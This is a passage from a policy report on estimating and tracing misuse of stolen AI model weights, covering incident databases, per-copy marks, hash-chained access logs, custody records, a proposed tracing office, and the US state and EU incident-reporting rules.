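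Outsiders often read developers' reports, and journalists read reports from both. A high-profile attack is also more likely to reach every list than a small fraud. Both patterns make the estimated number of hidden cases too low. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) describes the same bias in estimates of unrecorded deaths at sea. It estimated that existing records held 53 to 72 percent of fatal incidents and missed between 608 and 1,390. That range is wide, even though the study had far more data than anyone has on the misuse of stolen models.

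Misuse that neither group can observe is a more serious problem. Suppose the 100 estimated cases all involved hosted models, and criminals committed another 900 offences with stolen weights on private machines. If none of the 900 appeared on either list, the estimate would still be 100.

Decoy servers could provide a list that is mostly independent of developers and the press. The attackers that Help Net Security described sent Symantec's decoy their entire set of working instructions, so a decoy can reveal how an operation works as well as that it exists. But decoys attract attackers who look for other people's unprotected models, partly to avoid the account bans that would put them on a developer's list. The two lists might therefore overlap too little, which would make the estimate too high.

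Statisticians have more elaborate methods, some of which allow for linked lists, but the choice of method can affect the estimate. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied six methods to records of veterans of the 1991 Gulf War with ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The estimates for those who had served in the war zone ranged from 40 to 53 cases. Disease records include a diagnosis and a patient's name, so they are much easier to match than records of anonymous frauds would be.

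A developer that disliked a high estimate could lower it by adding outsiders' cases to its own list, since this would increase the overlap. Each list should therefore record who first found each case and how. The method is worth trying for misuse through hosted models, where both groups find a reasonable number of cases, but not yet for stolen weights, because neither group has a list worth comparing.

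### What AI incident databases contain

Two public databases might supply some of the missing data. Volunteers submit news reports and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group them into incidents. The OECD's monitor automates most of this work with language models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents in the spring of 2026, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 and also 5,312 *hazards*, events that could plausibly have led to harm.

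The OECD's total is six times as large, but it may count the same event more than once. Its software groups related articles within a four-day window, so an article published a week later can become a separate incident. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries from 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm in the United States. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

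The human-edited database can give unstable totals too. A language model searching it for the same kind of harm counted two instances in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries that each covered many users or chatbots. Anyone counting misuse has to decide whether an entry about a gang that sent 5,000 fraudulent messages counts as one case or 5,000.

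Neither total is a count of news reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2026, or about four per incident. It also reproduces a classification with a "model theft" label, which would help only if it were strictly defined. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) has the same phrase in its title, but the entry combines two unrelated events, a distillation accusation and the accidental release of Claude Code's source code. Neither event involved copied weights, so a search for "model theft" could return the entry as a false positive.

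A search can also miss real losses. The AI Incident Database's LLaMA page lists four incidents, but not the 2023 leak. The leak may be filed under another name, as is an entry about sexual chatbots, which appears on a separate page for people using LLaMA. A researcher would have to download the whole database and read the likely entries instead of relying on a model's page.

The editors' work affects trends in the AI Incident Database, so growth in its entries does not by itself mean that AI was causing harm more often. Atherton (2026), who edits the database, reported 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026. Some concerned recent events, but others came from older reporting or from deliberate searches on one subject, including a cluster from Kosovo. By early November, the database's entries were numbered up to 1812.

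The databases also depend on what journalists notice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of companies' risk disclosures, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A theft from a small developer in a non-English-speaking country could easily be missed. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps before an incident appears in a database: someone has to detect it, recognise AI's role, record it and report it, and then the report has to reach the database and be accepted as relevant. If half the remaining cases passed each step, only one in 64 would appear.

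These sources cannot easily serve as the two lists in a capture-recapture estimate. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share many news sources. A third source, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, reclassifies the records in the AI Incident Database, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). If the tracker and the database were treated as separate lists, nearly every case would appear on both, and the estimated number of missing cases would be wrongly close to zero.

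### What anyone could calculate today

The available records support rough versions of some measures:

| Measure | Possible now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed thefts and leaks per year | Yes, by hand from public cases | Losses that developers have not disclosed |
| Time from theft to discovery | No | The date of copying, from access logs |
| Time from theft to first known misuse | Only a doubtful figure for LLaMA | Evidence linking a misuse to a particular copy |
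| Share of misuses with the model identified | Yes, for published cases | Cases that never reached the press or a threat report |
| Traced share at each level | Partly, for three known losses | Recipient lists, marks and the developers' findings |
| Share of copies with a unique mark | No | Developers' inventories |

A hand count gives one well-documented loss in each of three years: NovelAI in 2022, LLaMA in 2023 and Miqu in 2024. Only the NovelAI loss involved an intruder. The count is a minimum because it includes only losses that became public.

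The AI Incident Database publishes a chart of reporting lag, the time between an incident's date and its first published report (*Apps and Summaries*). A developer could discover a theft within an hour and say nothing for a year, or learn about it from the report itself, so reporting lag can't replace access logs as a measure of time to discovery.

Measuring the share of misuses in which the model was identified would take more work but no secret data. MIT's tracker labels about half of reported incidents as intentional. A researcher could read those several hundred entries and note whether each includes the model's name and what evidence supports it. The sample would be unusual because the AI systems in the tracker are most often used to make deepfake videos. A language model assigns the labels, so the researcher would also need to check some entries marked unintentional.

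For the other measures, developers hold most of the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot analyse incident reports that developers keep private. The AI Incident Database tried to partly fill this gap by inviting companies to respond to its entries, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found very few official responses. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs a site where companies can report attacks on AI systems confidentially, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Confidentiality may persuade more companies to take part, but outsiders would still need MITRE to publish clearly defined totals.

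In the autumn of 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to illegally access their weights. Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about his letters. Full answers would be the best data yet on attempted theft, but one company might count every suspicious login as an attempt while another counted only intruders who reached the weights. To compare their numbers, Khanna would need to give all five the same definition of an attempt and ask how each had searched.

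## What marking, logging and record-keeping would have to change

Developers can answer questions like Khanna's only from records they made before a theft. An investigator who finds a suspect file needs a mark that identifies the copy, a record of who received that copy, and a log of who opened it. Few developers have said publicly whether they keep all three. Whether anyone outside the company learns of the loss depends on reporting laws, and the American ones don't cover most thefts.

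### A different mark in each copy

The imaginary developer Alder would need to put a different mark in each research partner's copy and in each internal copy that staff can read directly.

A simpler identifier already exists, but it stops matching if the file changes at all. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. With the widely used function SHA-256, "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Two different files practically never give the same string, so a site that hosts models can compare each upload's hash with those of known leaked files and block exact copies with almost no false matches.

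The same sensitivity makes a hash useless once somebody alters the file. Changing one parameter in a trillion leaves the model working as before but gives it a completely different hash. The people who converted the leaked Miqu file to other formats would have changed its hash without trying to hide anything. Alder could hash each layer separately, so that if a thief retrained a few layers, the others would still be recognisable, but retraining or quantising the whole model would defeat this method too.

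Hashes and marks therefore work best together. A different mark in each partner's copy also gives each copy its own hash, so Alder can trace an unaltered leaked file to the partner in seconds. If the hash matches none of the copies, Alder can try to read the mark.

Alder also has to be able to prove that it did not rewrite its list of recipients after the leak to blame somebody convenient. One solution is to calculate a receipt on the day of delivery:

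receipt = hash(copy number + holder + mark + random number)

Alder sends the receipt to an outside body, which learns nothing from it. If the copy leaks, Alder reveals the four items and the outside body repeats the calculation. If Alder had changed the holder's name, the result would not match the receipt. The random number stops someone who steals the receipts from guessing likely holders and checking each guess.

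A dated receipt would also help settle who copied whom in the dispute with Birch. But it would not stop a dishonest employee at Alder from writing partner 17's mark into another file and leaking that file. Alder should therefore let very few people read the list of marks, and log each time someone reads it.

Because many marks fade when someone retrains the model, Alder should also publish tests of how well its marks survive. It should report which changes the testers made, how many marks they could still read, how often they found a match in an unrelated model, and whether they tried to remove the mark on purpose. Outsiders should run the tests knowing how the method works but not the secret list, since a capable thief might know the same. Alder can publish the results without publishing the method.

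### A log that shows when someone has rewritten it

Alder's access log needs an entry every time an account or machine reads, copies or decrypts the weights. Google found Linwei Ding's early uploads in its network history, but an insider who controlled such a history could have deleted the relevant lines. Developers can make deletions detectable by linking each entry to the one before it:

hash of entry *n* = hash(text of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

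Here are three entries from such a log, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Event | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Server 8 loads the weights | 7c1e | a940 |
| 102 | Account lab-3 reads the whole file | a940 | 5f2b |
| 103 | Server 9 loads the weights | 5f2b | e06d |

Suppose the thief used the account lab-3 and wants to hide it.

1. He deletes entry 102. Entry 103 still contains 5f2b, but the entry now before it has the hash a940, so anyone who checks the log finds the gap.
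2. He tries editing entry 102 instead, so that it describes an ordinary server start. The new text gives a new hash, which no longer matches the 5f2b in entry 103.
3. He recalculates entry 103 and every later entry. A computer can do this in seconds, and the log is consistent again.
4. Alder's auditor, however, has been receiving the latest hash every ten minutes. The rewritten log does not produce the hashes the auditor holds, so the auditor knows that someone changed it.

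The fourth step is essential because a thief who controls the machine can rebuild a chain that exists in only one place, or cut off its most recent entries without breaking any link. With an outside copy of the hashes, he has at most ten minutes to do either. The auditor does not need to see the entries until there is something to investigate.

A complete chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the auditor received the matching hash. It can't reveal events that Alder never logged, such as someone copying a forgotten backup in a storeroom. An intruder who controls the machine that writes the entries can leave out his own read from the start. The chain will also preserve misleading entries, such as a badge scan that a colleague made for Ding while he was in China.

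Encryption can reduce the number of unlogged reads. Alder can store the weights only in encrypted form and keep the key on a separate machine, which releases it only after writing a log entry. Someone who copies the file from the storeroom then can't use it unless he also steals the key. He could instead copy the weights from a server that had already decrypted them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. According to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers who sign it agree to encrypt unreleased weights, keep the keys on dedicated chips and decrypt the weights only into temporary memory. The code also calls for an alert when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. Signatories may use other measures if these meet the same objectives.

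Alder can also check key releases against server starts, as it would check full reads of the file.

### Who holds which copy

A mark leads to a copy number, and a *custody record* gives the history of that copy. For copy 17, it might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mark and hash | Stored separately under the copy number |
| Holder | A university laboratory, with one named person responsible |
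| Purpose | Testing for biological risks, until 30 June |
| Location | Two servers at a named cloud provider |
| Who can decrypt it | Twelve researchers, each with their own account |
| Transfers | None |
| End | Laboratory reports deletion on 2 July; Alder cancels the key on 3 July |

If users had had separate accounts instead of a shared login, the investigators of copy 17 would have had a name to start from, although someone else could have used that person's account.

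If a laboratory duplicates its copy, both files carry the same mark. If it then keeps one on its own server and the other with a cloud provider, a leaked file could have come from either. Alder should therefore forbid duplication and issue another, separately marked copy on request. Evaluators and customers who can use the model on Alder's own machines do not need a copy.

The record for each copy at a cloud provider also needs to include who holds the decryption key. A provider that stores only an encrypted file is a much less likely source of a leak than one whose servers decrypt the model to run it. The break-in at the hosting company Fireworks AI shows why this matters.

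No record can prove that a holder destroyed a copy. The laboratory can delete one file, sign the form and keep another. Cancelling the key helps only if nobody saved a decrypted version. Alder can at least ask every holder once a year to confirm what it still has, and calculate

unaccounted copies = copies issued − copies confirmed as held − copies reported destroyed

If Alder has issued 60 copies, and holders confirm 41 and report destroying 16, three are unaccounted for. Bad paperwork may explain the gap, as it may explain some of the guns missing from American dealers' stock. But the calculation shows Alder where to look, and it would provide a reliable denominator for the share of copies with a unique mark.

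The EU code includes part of this system. Its stated aim is accountability for all stored copies of unreleased weights "across all devices and locations", and it asks for a secure internal register of where they are. To trace a leak, a developer would also have to record each copy's holder, purpose and mark in that register.

### An office to answer trace requests

Police who seize an unknown model file do not know which developer to ask. A tracing office could direct their request, as ATF's National Tracing Center does for guns, without holding any weights itself. It would need a contact at each developer, the receipts described earlier, and basic facts about each closed model, such as the number and size of its layers. A trace could run as follows:

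1. Police send the office the file's hash and its layout, but not the file.
2. The office asks developers whether the hash matches any copy they issued. If none does, it uses the layout to make a shortlist of possible developers.
3. Each developer on the shortlist runs its test for marks on the suspect file, on a sealed machine at the office. The developer does not take the file away, and the police do not see how the test works.
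4. A developer that finds a match reports the model, the copy number and the chance of a false match.
5. The office checks the receipt for that copy and gives the holder's name to the police.
6. When the case closes, the office records which of the four levels of tracing investigators reached.

The last step would make it possible to calculate the share of submitted files that are traced. Like ATF's figure, that share would leave out every case in which police found no file.

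Developers would have a reason to deny a match that embarrassed them. The office could check their honesty by occasionally submitting a file it knew was marked, without telling the developer it was a test. It could also set a deadline for replies. American gun dealers have 24 hours to answer a trace request, but reading a mark from a large model may take longer, so a few days would be more realistic.

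Only police and other authorities investigating a specific case should be able to request a trace. Otherwise a competitor could request traces to find out who Alder's customers are. The office should publish totals, as ATF does under the limits Congress has set, and keep the names of holders confidential.

Tracing a leaked copy does not require any user's conversations. Those matter when police have text from a crime and want to know whether a hosted model wrote it. The developer can search its own request logs, answer yes or no, and hand over the account holder's details only if a court orders it. Users' requests also need to be deleted much sooner than the records of who opened the weights, which may be useful years later and contain nothing about customers.

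A government might place the office in its police cybercrime unit or in a public institute that already tests AI models. An institute would probably win developers' trust more easily, while police have more experience with evidence. Either would have little power over a thief or a developer in another country. Governments could name contact points for one another's requests, as they do under the International Tracing Instrument, but they would run the same risk that many requests are answered without a match.

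### What four sets of rules say about stolen weights

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents involving model weights, and the EU code has its own reporting commitment. The state texts come from AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315).

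| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does theft alone trigger a report? | No, it must result in death or bodily injury | No, same condition | No, same condition | Yes |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 5 days after the developer becomes aware |
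| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Yearly anonymised report | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 | None in the reporting commitment |
| Status | Enacted September 2025 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Signed July 2026 | Voluntary; released July 2025 |

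The state laws use the same definition of a *critical safety incident*. It includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. An analysis for the California State Assembly gives the same definition.

The laws also cover harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, so a theft could cut Alder's market value by billions of dollars without giving the company anything to report.

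New York's law originally covered more incidents than California's. The bill the State Senate first considered covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the weights. An incident counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The list was still in the act when National Law Review summarised its disclosure duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment dropped the broader trigger but kept a much shorter deadline than California's.

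Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, Springfield Business Journal reported. *Big tech, meet big oversight*, by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, advised companies to review their plans for handling incidents before January 2027.

The EU code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. Signatories must report an exfiltration even if they only suspect it "with reasonable likelihood". They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must keep the documentation for at least five years.

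Georgetown University's research centre CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers may show compliance in other ways. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later.

### Thefts that the rules miss

Applied to some possible cases, the rules give these results:

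| Event | State laws | EU code, if the developer has signed |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state copies a frontier model and uses it in secret | No report | Report, if the developer finds or suspects the theft |
| Criminals use stolen frontier weights in a $200 million fraud, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report of the theft |
| An attack with stolen frontier weights kills a hospital patient, and the developer learns of the link | Report | Report |
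| The same attack, but nobody identifies the model | No report | Report only if the developer has noticed the theft |
| An approved partner leaks a copy from its own server, and nobody is hurt | No report | Unclear |

The state laws therefore exclude the thefts that governments might most want to know about. A spy agency that uses a stolen model for research may never injure anyone in a way outsiders can connect to the theft. The laws would not have covered any of the three best-known losses either. Meta trained the largest LLaMA model, which had 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

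The injury condition also distorts any traced share calculated from the reports. Alder has to report a death only if it learns that its stolen weights contributed, which requires someone to identify the model first. Suppose five thefts lead to deaths and investigators identify the model in two of them. Developers would report only those two, so the traced share calculated from the reports would be 100 percent when the true share was 40 percent.

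California's first yearly report will probably include no thefts of weights. That could mean that no thefts occurred, or that several occurred but injured nobody. Outsiders could not check which was true, because the individual reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states.

The EU code is much better suited to counting thefts, but its wording leaves some doubt about which ones it covers. A partner's leak may fall outside the definition because the partner had permission to hold the weights, and because the file left the partner's storage rather than the developer's. The reporting commitment also refers to breaches resulting from a model's "involvement", which is an awkward way to describe the theft of a drive holding the weights. Since the code explicitly lists exfiltration, the broader reading is more sensible, and the AI Office could confirm it.

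The states' incident report forms require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Reports under the EU code should give the start and end dates, the model, the chain of events and eventually the root cause. These details would help measure the time from theft to discovery if developers also gave the date they discovered the theft. To measure how often misuse is traced, both systems would also need to collect the copy number and how investigators identified it.

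The most valuable change would be for the states to require a confidential report of any confirmed copying of a closed frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. Hosting companies and customers that lose a copy should have the same duty, because the present laws apply to the company that trained the model. The yearly total of these reports would then give some indication of how often weights are stolen.

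An Illinois law also provides a way to check custody records. Large developers there must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they meet the law's framework requirements, which include following their own framework. If Alder committed in its framework to keeping a chained log and a record of every copy, the auditor could check for both. But the law does not require Alder to make that commitment.

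### The withdrawn export rule

For a few months, the United States had a rule that would have created official records of some lawful transfers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most capable closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and gave companies based in the United States and certain allied countries more freedom.

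In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The bureau said the requirements would have burdened companies and damaged relations with the many countries the rule placed in a second tier.

A licence application would have named the foreign recipient, providing an outside record of where some copies went. It would not have covered thefts or copies that stayed in the country. A custody record would be more useful for tracing, and a developer can keep one without government approval for each transfer.

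### Cost, secrecy and open release

Storing the logs would cost very little. If servers load a model 10,000 times a day and each entry takes up 500 bytes, a year of entries fills less than 2 gigabytes. Staff would be a larger expense. Five people at $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, or about 2 percent of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. Researchers would also lose time waiting for approval or for a separately marked copy. These measures seem reasonable for a company with a frontier model, but a small developer with an ordinary one would gain much less from them.

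A register could also help a thief, who could use it to find every copy, identify the holders with the weakest security and learn which marks to remove. Alder should keep the marks, the holders' names and the locations in separate systems, linked only by copy number, and give the tracing office only receipts. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because if someone steals the list of marks, Alder can change the marks in future copies but not in those it has already sent out. Alder still needs a list of locations, even if it never intends to trace anything, because its security team can't protect copies without knowing where they are.

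Persuading companies to report thefts may be harder than solving the technical problems. A developer that reports a theft risks losing customers and being sued, and reporting anonymously offers limited protection when only a few companies train such models. Regulators could delay publication, for example by releasing each year's total twelve months later. Penalties alone are unlikely to persuade developers to report. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that meets the laws' $500 million revenue threshold.

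A duty to report also gives developers another reason not to search their logs. New York and Illinois weaken this incentive a little by counting the reporting deadline from when a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it has not finished investigating. Staged thefts and outside audits would weaken the incentive more.

Open release ends custody, because there are no approved holders to record. A hosting site could in theory put a different mark in each download, but if one person uploaded his copy elsewhere, thousands of strangers could end up with copies carrying his mark. The publisher can still plant a mark that identifies the model.

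The EU code's security commitment stops applying to a model when its developer publishes the weights. It also exempts any closed model that is less capable than at least one model people can already download. This makes sense for limiting harm, because a thief who wanted only the model's abilities could download the better one. But a developer that stopped keeping custody records for its older models would lose evidence about its own security, since an intruder who can copy last year's weights unnoticed may be able to copy this year's the same way.
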